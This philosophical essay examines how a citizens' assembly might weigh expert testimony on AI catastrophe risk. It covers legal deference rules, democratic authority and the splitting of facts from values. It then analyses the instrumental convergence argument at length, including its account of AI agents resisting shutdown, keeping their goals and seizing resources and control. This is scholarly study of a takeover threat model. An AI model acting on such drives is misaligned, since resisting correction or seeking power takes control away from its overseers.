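Cheng argues that jurors should defer to the expert community, because an individual expert may be biased, incompetent or wrong. On this view, jurors should rely on an expert witness's testimony only as evidence of what her colleagues think.

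The rule would help in a case like the one over Bendectin. Researchers in the field know how easily a study can miss a real effect, so their collective opinion should already allow for it. The juror benefits from their knowledge without having to learn statistics.

In *Embracing Deference*, Cheng, Currier and Hampton (2023) argue that Judge Hand's old puzzle about how jurors can choose between experts arises equally for a judge sitting alone or an official in an administrative hearing. The people who run legal institutions are almost never experts in the science before them. Cheng and colleagues would have all of these decision-makers ask what the relevant experts believe. A citizens' assembly is in the same situation, so its members would ask whether the relevant experts believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, instead of asking whether it could.

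### Finding the consensus

Even sympathetic critics doubt that lay people can answer the new question. In a reply also titled *The Consensus Rule*, Robert Evans (2022), a sociologist at Cardiff University, agrees that courts should start from the collective view of experts. But he thinks jurors would soon be arguing about what the consensus is, how strong it is and whose it is.

The wording of a claim affects how many experts accept it, because they agree more readily on a modest claim than on a bold one. More researchers will accept that a drug has some association with a disease than that it causes the disease. Similarly, more AI researchers would presumably accept that AI could cause a catastrophe than that it probably will. A juror told to defer to the experts would also have to choose which ones, because practical problems tend to involve several fields, which may disagree, and people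 with long practical experience sometimes know things that the scientists have missed.

She would make that choice using ordinary social cues, such as who seems honest. Evans points out that Cheng himself considers those cues a bad way to judge experts on science. Evans thinks they are no better for judging experts on what other experts believe, since an outsider knows little about how a scientific field works.

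The lawyer Nathan Schachtman rejects the idea entirely. In *Cheng's Proposed Consensus Rule for Expert Witnesses* (Schachtman Law, 2022), he calls it a typical law professor's reform, without practical support. In *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule* (Schachtman Law), he gives examples of consensus statements that he thinks courts should not have to follow.

In 1997 a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified crystalline silica dust as a known human carcinogen. A member of the group later wrote that the decision was not unanimous, and that he thought the group would probably not have reached it without the instruction to consider hazard and not risk. A hazard can cause harm, whereas risk also depends on how likely the harm is. Schachtman complains that within months American regulators were citing silica's "risk" of lung cancer, though the evidence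 had not changed.

Members of an AI panel could easily make the same mistake. "AI could cause human extinction" describes a hazard, but a member who hears that most experts accept this statement may conclude that most experts expect extinction.

Schachtman also mentions the diabetes drug Avandia. In 2007 an analysis of earlier studies linked it to heart attacks, and an advisory committee recommended stronger warnings. As he reads the evidence, a large clinical trial later cleared the drug. He objects that a court bound by the apparent consensus of 2007 would have had no reason to examine the analysis that produced it. Deference does carry this risk, but the example does not show that jurors would have done better, because they would have had to spot a flaw in the analysis before the clinical trial exposed it.

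His most telling example is Cheng's own article. Cheng, who has a doctorate in statistics, wrote that statisticians had concluded that the usual 5% threshold for a significant result did more harm than good. Schachtman says the paper Cheng cites does not support this, and that in 2021 a task force appointed by the president of the American Statistical Association endorsed the continued use of significance testing. If Schachtman is right, even a trained statistician can misreport his field's consensus, and whoever compiles a briefing on AI could make the same mistake.

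In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) try to defend the idea against both kinds of criticism. They propose that a judge hold a pretrial hearing where scientists and sociologists testify about what a field believes and how firmly. If the judge found a consensus, she would instruct the jury to follow it. Judges would assess consensus repeatedly and could become good at it, whereas most jurors would be attempting it for the first time.

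In reply to Schachtman, Caudill and colleagues say that a lawyer could still challenge an expert's account of the consensus, for instance if it rested on suspect data. They also deny that experts would spend more time arguing about who belongs to the relevant community than they already spend arguing about the science. An assembly could divide the work in the same way by asking a separate body to establish what experts believe before the first session. That would relieve members of a difficult task but give the separate body great influence over the result.

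### When there is no consensus

Cheng's rule gives a clear answer when the experts agree. When they don't, a court can rely on the burden of proof. The plaintiff has to show that the drug caused the disease, so under Cheng's rule she loses if she cannot show that scientists believe it did.

An assembly has no plaintiff, so its organisers would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Members would act as if there were no danger until it was proven if the burden fell on those who fear a catastrophe, but would treat the danger as real until the experts agreed otherwise if it fell on the developers. Either choice would go far towards settling the recommendation before anyone had deliberated.

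Evans's alternative seems better suited to a panel. When there is only a partial consensus, he would have the judge describe how widely each expert community shares each view. Both sides could call experts from any community the judge considers relevant. His example is fingerprint identification, which fingerprint examiners consider reliable but some academics do not. He would deny expert status only to witnesses with no credible expert community behind them, such as specialists in identifying speakers by "voiceprint", a discredited technique.

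In their joint article, Caudill and colleagues would return to the *Daubert* system when a judge could find no consensus. The judge would exclude the fringe, and jurors would again have to choose between disagreeing experts, even though Caudill and colleagues doubt that jurors can do this well. Their proposal therefore replaces deference with something close to first-hand evaluation when the question is most disputed.

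Schachtman adds that a judge may often take the absence of a statement from professional societies as a sign that the profession finds the evidence of harm weak at best. Societies tend to issue statements when the evidence that something causes harm is strong, and rarely announce that it doesn't. Drawing this inference from silence is riskier for a new danger, because a profession may also be silent when it has not yet studied the matter.

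### What the briefing would contain

A deference-based briefing on AI catastrophe that followed these writers' advice would need at least the following headings. Each entry describes what the organisers would have to supply.

1. *The claim.* The exact wording put to the experts, with "could happen" kept apart from "will probably happen", and any time limit.
2. *The relevant fields.* Which kinds of expert know something about the claim, which part of it each kind knows about, and who decided this.
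3. *How opinion divides.* The range of views in each field, including the proportion of people who did not answer or had no opinion.
4. *How the experts reached their views.* Who worked the question out separately, who examined someone else's reasoning, and who seems to be repeating it.
5. *Training and experience.* What the leading figures on each side have studied and done, and how closely it relates to the claim.
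6. *Interests.* Who pays them, and what else they stand to gain or lose, with the same questions put to believers and doubters.
7. *Past predictions.* What they forecast and what happened, with failures included and a rule for choosing the forecasts that the organisers fixed in advance.
8. *Conduct in argument.* Whether each side has answered the other's main objections, and whether it describes them fairly.
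9. *What to do if the experts disagree.* How members should vote when they can find no consensus and no good reason to prefer one camp.

A compiler could fill in some of these with an ordinary search, because employers and academic posts are usually public, as are many past predictions. The fourth heading would take far more work, because surveys record what people believe but seldom how they came to believe it. The eighth requires someone who understands the objections well enough to recognise an answer to them.

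The last heading is worth keeping, even if it looks like an admission of failure. Members need to know before they vote whether they may report that the experts are divided and recommend precautions on that basis, or whether they have to pick a side. Hardwig advises suspending belief in such cases where possible, but an assembly that has promised recommendations by its final weekend may not have that option.

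## Democratic authority and the proposal to split the question

In a country of 60 million people, an assembly of 150 has one member for every 400,000. Everyone else hears no speakers and reads no briefing, but would have to live with whatever the government did on the assembly's advice. Under strict limits on AI, some of them would lose a job or a useful product. If the assembly recommended going ahead, all of them would share the danger. Like Brewer's litigant, they could fairly object to an arbitrary verdict. So the assembly needs a way of forming its judgement that both its members and the people outside it could accept.

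### Lafont's objection to blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, makes the best-known case against asking citizens to accept other people's political judgements. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that because laws coerce even those who voted against them, the winners owe the losers reasons that the losers could accept. A citizen can still regard a law she opposed as partly her own if her objections were seriously answered, but not if others bypassed her, even to reach a better decision. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of the book, Lafont finds this fault in proposals that require blind deference to majorities, experts or people chosen by lot.

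In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to her critics, Lafont uses "blind" more narrowly than most people do. She says that you defer blindly when you have no reason to expect the other person's decision to match the one you would make if you had the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Deference is not blind if you have reason to think that the person deciding shares your interests and values, even if you know nothing about the subject. But you can have excellent evidence that someone is usually right and still defer blindly, because the decision they consider right may go against what you care about.

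This definition limits what Lafont's argument proves about a panel and its experts. If members take the researchers' word for how likely an AI system is to resist correction, they remain ignorant of the subject but still decide what to do about it. If they also adopt the researchers' recommendation to halt development, they accept the researchers' judgment of how much wealth or freedom is worth giving up for safety. They have no particular reason to think researchers weigh those things as they would.

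Lafont makes much the same distinction. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she says that during the pandemic epidemiologists and economists could explain the hard choices, but citizens had to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives. She would even let experts set interest rates, as long as the public had first settled priorities such as preventing unemployment and inflation. Her objection therefore doesn't apply to most of a deference-based briefing, such as a report that most of these researchers think a catastrophe is possible. It would apply to a report that most of them want a moratorium, because members who defer to that view also adopt the researchers' priorities.

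The objection is stronger when the public has to defer to the panel. Supporters of binding assemblies value random selection because it makes the panel resemble the population, and study because it improves the panel's opinions. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Lafont argues that these two merits undermine each other. The members at first think much as the public does, but by the end many have changed their minds, sometimes drastically, and they have become more like experts than like their neighbours. If their verdict deserves special weight because it is better informed, organisers might do better still to appoint specialists, or to remove people with strong prejudices, as courts do when they choose a jury. Supporters could instead justify that weight by the members' resemblance to the public, but study has weakened the resemblance.

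Even a panel that perfectly mirrored the public would disagree. Lafont points out that someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. Suppose a lay panel on AI votes 60 to 40 for a moratorium. The minority heard the same speakers as the majority, so someone who wasn't on the panel cannot assume that she would have voted with the majority.

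Knowing only the result also makes it hard to adopt the decision as your own. Lafont gives the example of gene editing in human embryos, which people might permit for several incompatible reasons, each with different consequences for what else they should believe. The same is true of a moratorium on AI. If the panel wanted one because it would not tolerate even a tiny chance of extinction, then anyone who accepts that reason ought to want far more spent on preventing pandemics too. That wouldn't follow if the panel wanted a moratorium only because it distrusted AI companies.

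### Binding verdicts

Campaigners such as Pull the Plug want assemblies whose decisions bind the government, and Lafont opposes this outright. Voters can remove a politician who ignores them, but they have no such power over a panel member, who represents only herself. Supporters reply that members of past panels have behaved responsibly. Lafont answers that most of those panels only gave advice, and that people may behave differently once they have power and cannot be held to account. AI companies would have an obvious reason to try to influence a panel of a hundred people who could restrict their business.

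A binding verdict might not last, either. Lafont discusses a proposal by the political theorist Philip Pettit to have a commission, partly representative of the public, oversee criminal sentencing so that politicians can't exploit anger over a single terrible crime. She replies that in European countries no politician could easily bring back the death penalty, because an overwhelming majority of people have made up their minds against it. If a government informs only the panel, the next politician can still stir up the public. A limit on AI that only a panel understood would have the same weakness once it became expensive.

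Lafont would keep panels as advisers and leave the decision to the public, for example in a referendum. If members change their minds after studying a question, that is a sign to everyone else that the majority view may need another look, and a minority can cite it as independent evidence.

Two Canadian provinces tried this with assemblies on electoral reform. *Deliberative Systems* (Mansbridge 2012) reports that 58% of voters in British Columbia supported their assembly's proposal, against 37% in Ontario. Both proposals failed, British Columbia's because the government had required 60%. The press in British Columbia was more favourable to the idea of an assembly and spent somewhat more time on how it had worked. British Columbia's assembly had no budget for explaining its recommendation to the public, so the job fell largely to journalists. An assembly on AI would need money to publish its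 reasons as well as to reach its conclusions.

### Using a panel as a proxy

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren had defended a more trusting use of panels in *Two trust-based uses of minipublics in democratic systems* (2012). On Lafont's account of their chapter, a citizen who has no opinion on a referendum question, and lacks the time or interest to form one, can reasonably vote as the panel recommends without studying its evidence. The panel's members are ordinary people like her who have already studied it.

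Warren and John Gastil give the broader reason in *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* (2015). Even the most attentive citizen cannot know enough to judge most of the public decisions that affect her, so she has to trust somebody, and democracies offer her little help in choosing whom. Warren and Gastil think panels could serve as "trusted information proxies" and help her use her limited time well.

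Lafont answers that unless the panel is unanimous, such a citizen has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does. This seems too strong. If a representative panel divides 75 to 25 after careful study, and the citizen knows of nothing that sets her apart from the average citizen, she would have had about a 75% chance of siding with the majority. Lafont accepts a similar argument from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who imagines someone who defers to majority rule because a mathematical proof has convinced her that, under certain conditions, it gives her what she wants more often than any other rule would. Lafont agrees that this person does not defer blindly.

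MacKenzie and Warren seem to be right about a citizen with no settled view and fairly typical values. Lafont is right about people who know that their values are unusual, and almost nobody could decide how to vote from a panel result of 52 to 48. She also has a point that following the panel affects other citizens. If 65% of voters favour a measure on reflection and another 15% follow the panel, it passes with 80%, and its opponents appear to face much more considered support than exists.

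Ballange (2024) thinks that enthusiasts for panels have underestimated what it takes to deserve trust. On this view, the public should trust a panel only if its deliberations were open throughout and its members can justify the outcome to people who did not take part. Openness would let outsiders see whether special interests had too much influence on the members. The need to justify the outcome affects the choice of briefing. If a member judged the arguments herself, she can tell a neighbour what convinced her, but he may need a weekend of his own to follow it. If she relied on experts, she can say which ones and why she trusted them, and he could check some of that in an evening, but he would still not know why the panel preferred one policy to another.

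### Why being right does not put you in charge

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not by itself entitle someone to rule. Similarly, a doctor who knows far better than you whether you need an operation still needs your consent to perform it, even if you would be foolish to refuse. Estlund thinks power over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably doubt any claim that one group is wise enough to rule the rest. Highly educated people, for instance, may share a bias that nobody has yet noticed.

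If Estlund is right, correctly putting the danger from AI at 20% would not give a group of researchers the right to stop it, and three months of briefing would not give a panel that right either. But his argument is about who may give orders, and it is no reason to disbelieve an expert. A panel could accept everything the researchers told it about the danger and still deny that the researchers should decide what to do.

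Estlund also thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to reach better decisions than chance would. Lafont considers a citizen whom his book has persuaded that majority voting is the procedure most likely to find the correct answer. She says this citizen would still be deferring blindly, because a correct decision might not fit the citizen's own interests and values. That worry is less serious when the question is whether AI could kill everyone, since that would serve hardly anyone's interests. It is much more serious when the question is how much to sacrifice to make a catastrophe less likely, because people with the same information can want quite different things.

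### Christiano's division of labour

This difference suggests a third way to brief a panel, which is to assign factual questions to one group and value questions to another. Thomas Christiano's version is the most developed. His theory is about whole democracies, though he notes that citizens' juries already use a small-scale version when experts brief them.

Christiano first argues that most people are too busy with a job and a household to study policy. Working out the effects of a minimum wage, for example, is a full-time job. He insists that talent has nothing to do with it, because even a physicist is an ordinary citizen when the subject is economics. But people learn about their own interests and values in everyday life. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), he therefore asks citizens to choose society's aims and leaves others most of the work of finding the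 means.

Christiano uses "aims" to mean the things people value for their own sake, the limits they place on what the state may do, and the trade-offs between them. Parties put together packages of aims, and citizens choose between them at elections. Legislators then bargain over the differences. Experts and officials work out which laws would achieve the aims and what else those laws would do. He thinks this leaves citizens "in the driver's seat", as long as everyone else pursues the aims citizens chose.

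*values only voting* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, observes that Christiano restricts what voters decide without restricting what the government may do. Voters would therefore depend heavily on people whose work they cannot assess. Officials might pursue their own aims, and legislators might ignore the relevant science because they do not understand it.

Christiano relies on four checks. The first, which he calls solidarity, is that experts who share a party's aims have a reason to serve them faithfully even when nobody is watching. The second is overlapping understanding. An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to the public. Each explanation loses some detail, but someone at every stage knows enough to notice certain mistakes. The third is competition, because rival parties employ experts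 who look for each other's errors. The fourth is sanctions. An expert who makes a clear mistake may lose her reputation or her access to politicians, and voters can throw out a government.

Together these checks are supposed to let experts rule out theories that have no substantial support in their field, leaving legislators to choose among the rest. Christiano accepts that a legislator often cannot say why she prefers one respectable theory to another. He still considers her decision legitimate because it is consistent with a theory that many experts support.

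Citizens also have some influence over the experts. They can point out problems that deserve research, and their experience may contradict a theory and force researchers to revise it. Christiano thinks experts need this contact with different parts of society because expertise that one group pays for is likely to reflect that group's interests. He concedes that parties and interest groups do not yet adequately represent everyone in his own society.

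That concession matters a good deal for AI. Rival experts criticise one another freely, but DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, a summary of a talk by Claudia Chwalisz, notes that expertise is concentrated in a handful of private firms. A policy analyst can check an economist's claims against published statistics, whereas much of the evidence about a new AI model may be available only to the people who built it. An assembly's organisers could supply some of the missing competition by having researchers who worry about catastrophe and researchers who doubt it question each other's estimates in front of the members.

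### Splitting the AI question

Chwalisz ends her talk with a short version of the split, in which experts say what is possible and public deliberation shows what is desirable. An August 2026 forum essay, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, more specifically recommends that assemblies say what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. It advises against having them diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis requires speed and specialised knowledge, and giving members the necessary information could be dangerous. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand.

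The essay does not say who should estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. But its reasons for leaving incidents to specialists suggest that they should make the estimate too, and the procedure would then run roughly like this:

1. Organisers define the outcome and the period, for example an AI catastrophe within twenty years.
2. Experts estimate its probability under present policy and under each alternative, and say what each alternative would cost.
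3. The panel decides the highest probability it will accept, and what it would give up to get below it.
4. Officials choose the cheapest policy that meets the panel's limit.

Members would not have to judge the case for catastrophe themselves or let researchers decide what matters. Members would still need careful briefing on how much risk they were accepting. A limit of 1% for the whole period is much stricter than 1% a year, which comes to about 40% over fifty years. They would need to know what they might get in return, because someone might accept a risk in exchange for cures for major diseases but refuse the same risk for slightly better software. Experts would also have to estimate how likely those cures are.

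In practice, people do not always separate questions of value from questions of means. The essay's example of an assembly applying values is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies. Its members thought hard about fairness, but they started with an aim and spent much of their effort on how to achieve it. Stopping an AI panel from doing the same would be hard and perhaps undesirable, since people often discover what they value by comparing policies.

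The split also does little to solve Lafont's problem about the public and the panel, because citizens outside the panel may disagree with its members about how much danger is acceptable. A national assembly that accepted a 1% chance of extinction would also be accepting it for people in other countries, who could not have been selected as members. This is a good reason to treat the panel's limit as advice and let the wider public argue about it.

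### Whether experts can leave values out

The procedure assumes that experts can give the panel an estimate free of value judgements. Richard Rudner attacked this assumption in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), with what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. You would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

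The Bendectin studies raised the same issue. An AI researcher who sees "no real evidence" of a coming catastrophe may have set a high standard of evidence to avoid embarrassing her field with a false alarm, and the panel's members might have preferred a lower one.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows that such choices come up long before anyone states a conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on several occasions and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts a borderline case as a tumour makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless chemical, while one who doesn't makes it more likely that they will permit a dangerous one. Someone testing whether an AI model deceives its users must classify similar borderline cases, and hundreds of them may affect one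 figure in the briefing, which is more than any panel could decide.

Douglas argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but that they are not evidence themselves. Her argument therefore does not make expert estimates worthless, but it does imply that members who receive a number have probably also received some of the experts' views about which mistakes are worse.

### Two estimates and a limit of 1%

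Disagreement among experts creates a more obvious difficulty. Suppose two camps of researchers both have good credentials, but one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe under present policy at 0.1% and the other at 20%. (These figures are invented, though real experts also disagree widely.) The panel deliberates for several weekends and decides to accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe.

The panel's decision does not settle whether the government must act, because that depends on which camp somebody believes. If the first camp is right, the danger is a tenth of the limit and development can continue, but if the second is right, the danger is twenty times the limit and the government must act. The same would be true had the panel chosen 0.5% or 10%, so the members' hard work on values has made no difference.

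Christiano's filter would accept both camps' views, since each has substantial expert support. On his view, a legislator could legitimately act on either estimate. That may be tolerable for a minimum wage, which a later government can change if it turns out badly, but it is much harder to accept when one of the two theories implies a one in five chance of an irreversible disaster.

Officials might try to combine the estimates instead, but they would have to choose a method.

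| How officials treat the two camps | Resulting estimate | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the larger camp, if most experts are doubters | 0.1% | Yes |
| Follow the larger camp, if most experts are worried | 20% | No |
| Take a simple average | About 10% | No |
| Average, with 97% of the weight on the doubters | About 0.7% | Yes |
| Average, with 95% of the weight on the doubters | About 1.1% | No |
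| Take the geometric mean of the odds | About 1.6% | No |

The two weighted averages show that a small change in confidence can reverse the answer. A member who was 95% confident in the doubters would have to conclude that the danger was too high, while one who was 97% confident would not. Few people could tell which level of confidence they had, however good their briefing.

### The case for keeping the split

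Defenders of the split can answer Rudner with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can state its probability and leave others to decide what to do, since different decisions call for different degrees of caution. Both camps in the example have done this. Rudner had anticipated the move and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has still accepted the claim that 20% is the right figure. Jeffrey's reply still helps, because a probability hides less than a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous". Experts could help further by giving a range and listing the judgements that affected it most.

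The panel could choose a rule for handling disagreement between the camps as well as a limit. The rule might be that the government should act if any substantial body of qualified experts puts the danger above 1%, or only if most qualified experts do. How cautious to be when experts disagree is largely a question of values, and citizens are as entitled to answer it as they are to set the limit. Choosing a rule would also openly assign the burden of proof, on which Cheng's rule for courts gives an assembly no guidance. People outside the panel could understand the rule and object to it without studying AI.

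This makes the split much better, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a qualified expert. Under the cautious rule, a small group of cranks who were certain of doom could trigger restrictions if officials treated them as a substantial body of experts. Averaging would not solve this, because a camp that put the danger at 100% would need less than 1% of the weight to push the average in the example above the limit. Under the majority rule, a company could change the result by getting enough of its own engineers included.

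The organisers could give this decision to a separate body, or they could let the members decide and brief them either on each camp's record and interests or on the reasons for its estimate. A panel that began by separating facts from values would then face the original choice between judging arguments and judging experts.

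## What a panel would have to follow to judge instrumental convergence

A panel that chose to judge the arguments would soon have to consider instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. This claim is central to the best-known argument for AI catastrophe, and the first sample briefing used a version of it. Some steps in that argument are common sense, but others depend on facts about AI systems that lay people could not check.

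### The argument in eight premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It could do all this without hating anyone, because these actions could help it win at chess. Omohundro expected such "drives" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

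The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list included survival, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) emphasized power more, along with the danger that people could permanently lose theirs.

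As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers will build AI agents that can plan and act in the world better than people can.
2. An agent can be highly capable whatever its final goal is.
3. Some of these agents will have goals that their makers did not intend and their tests did not reveal.
4. For most possible goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and gains resources.
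5. The goals that AI agents really end up with will be like most possible goals in this respect.
6. A capable agent will usually try to get what would help it succeed.
7. Some agents with unintended goals will give people's wishes so little weight that they do this against people's resistance, and on a scale that takes control away from people.
8. People will be unable to stop them.

If the first seven premises are true, some capable systems with unintended goals would resist correction and acquire resources at people's expense. If the eighth is also true, the result would be a catastrophe.

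Bostrom went from premise 4 to premise 6 in one sentence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that premise 6 is much weaker than premise 7. Most people pursue some money and power, but almost none try to take permanent control of humanity.

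### Ten outcomes

A small example shows how the formal version of the argument works. An agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of nine others. Nobody knows what it values, so suppose the value of each outcome is a separate random number between 0 and 1.

Two of these numbers will almost never be equal, and no outcome has an advantage over the rest, so each of the ten has one chance in ten of being the best. The agent prefers to shut down only if the shutdown outcome is the best. Staying on is therefore best nine times in ten, even though the example doesn't give the agent a wish to survive.

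A panel could check this in a few minutes with ten playing cards, numbered one to ten. A member shuffles them, deals one card to "shut down" and nine to "stay on", and sees which side has the ten.

A panel would find it harder to see how much the result depends on the set-up. The table shows what happens when one part of the set-up changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change to the example | How often staying on is best |
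|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| An agent that stays on gets one of the nine outcomes at random and cannot choose | 50% |
| The nine outcomes all have the same value as one another | 50% |
| Staying on costs the agent 0.2 | 70% |
| Staying on costs the agent 0.5 | 40% |
| Training ensures that shutdown is worth between 0.9 and 1 | 35% |

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow proves a more general version of the second row's result in *Instrumental Divergence*. An agent with random desires that makes a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, however many possible outcomes each has. Staying on has an advantage only because the agent can choose again later. In Gallow's example, an agent sees a new prize every day until it takes one, which ends the game. It will very probably pass up the first prize, because it is likely to prefer one of the many that come later.

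The last row gives both sides some support. Training that made shutdown very attractive would cut the figure by more than half, but the agent would still have a better option than shutting down about a third of the time.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a limited number of states. An agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and its optimal policy is the plan that collects the most reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

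"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged across many possible goals. In one example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

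The claim that "most" goals favour something is based on counting the ways a set of rewards can be rearranged among the states. For example, ten different values can be arranged among ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways. If one of those outcomes is shutdown, it gets the highest value in 362,880 of the arrangements, or one in ten.

Suppose one action leaves the agent a copy of every option that another action would, and perhaps some extra ones. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as the second. They also consider an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given resting place, so it tends to avoid the shutdown state, which it could never leave.

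The video game *Pac-Man* illustrates instrumental convergence. A player who dies is left with a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The proof covers only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later theorems extend it to some suboptimal agents and to agents that learn their goals. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense. They say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

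Predicting what a real AI system will do also requires assuming that training is about as likely to produce one arrangement of values as another. This is a strong form of premise 5, and Turner and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. They point out that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. A panel member told only that mathematicians had proved AI will seek power would not know that the prediction depends on this assumption.

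### Whether real goals are like random ones

Thorstad disputes the assumption with an example. Faced with an old lady at a crossing, he would quite like to help her and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He thinks that an intelligent system with a reasonable ability to learn values, and reasonable training, would similarly not depend on luck alone to avoid disaster.

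In his other example, engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has ninety outcomes and the rest of the world has nine, the agent would go to Dreamland ten times in eleven, by the same arithmetic as in the ten-outcome example.

If the arithmetic is a good guide to behaviour, developers have a remarkably easy way to make AI safe. If it isn't, that is presumably because a clever agent would see that the ninety outcomes are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad leans towards this second answer. If that is right, we can predict little about what an agent will do by counting the outcomes on each side. The same problem applies to the original result about shutdown.

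This is a good objection to counting possible goals, but it weakens the informal argument much less. A robot that has to fetch coffee gains nothing from Dreamland. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Developers mostly train agents to get things done, and shutdown usually hinders that kind of goal. So premise 5 could be true of survival even if real goals are nothing like random ones.

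However, whoever trains a robot to fetch coffee can also train it to stop when told. What the robot does then depends on how much weight it has learned to give each instruction, and no one can work out those weights from the coffee example or the theorem.

### Whether the means are worth their cost

Gallow grants that an AI system's desires might be random and still finds the argument weak. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. An agent whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources first.

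He finds that random desires favour three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later. He does not find that they favour survival or resources in general. For example, suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, despite the risk of death, because playing gives it the chance of further choices.

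Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say either. He concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but is mostly false.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He measures power by the range of outcomes an agent could bring about and how reliably it could do so. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position is better in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

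Tarsney uses this to defend the claim about survival. An agent that stays on could always do nothing, which would have roughly the same result as being off. So staying on takes away none of its options and usually adds some. A lay person could follow this argument in a minute. The argument is an idealisation, though, because it leaves out whatever the agent would have to do to avoid shutdown.

Most real choices involve giving up one kind of power for another, and Tarsney proves that it is then often impossible to tell which an agent with unknown goals would prefer. Suppose an agent in one position can rule out any one of ten possible outcomes, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In another position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four, leaving the other nine at one in twelve each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers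 the first position, because it can be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one in four chance instead of one in nine. The claim that agents seek power therefore doesn't help predict which position an agent would choose unless you know something about its goals.

But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Seeking such power would serve nearly any goal, unless the agent can already expect a very good result or would have to give up too much in the attempt. An agent surrounded by strong rivals, as even the most powerful people are today, has less reason to seek it. On this view, the argument depends heavily on how far AI systems surpass everyone else. Thorstad's paper appeared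 a year later but does not address this point.

An agent that gains from power might also stop well short of taking over. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. This is a reason to doubt premise 7 even if premise 6 is true.

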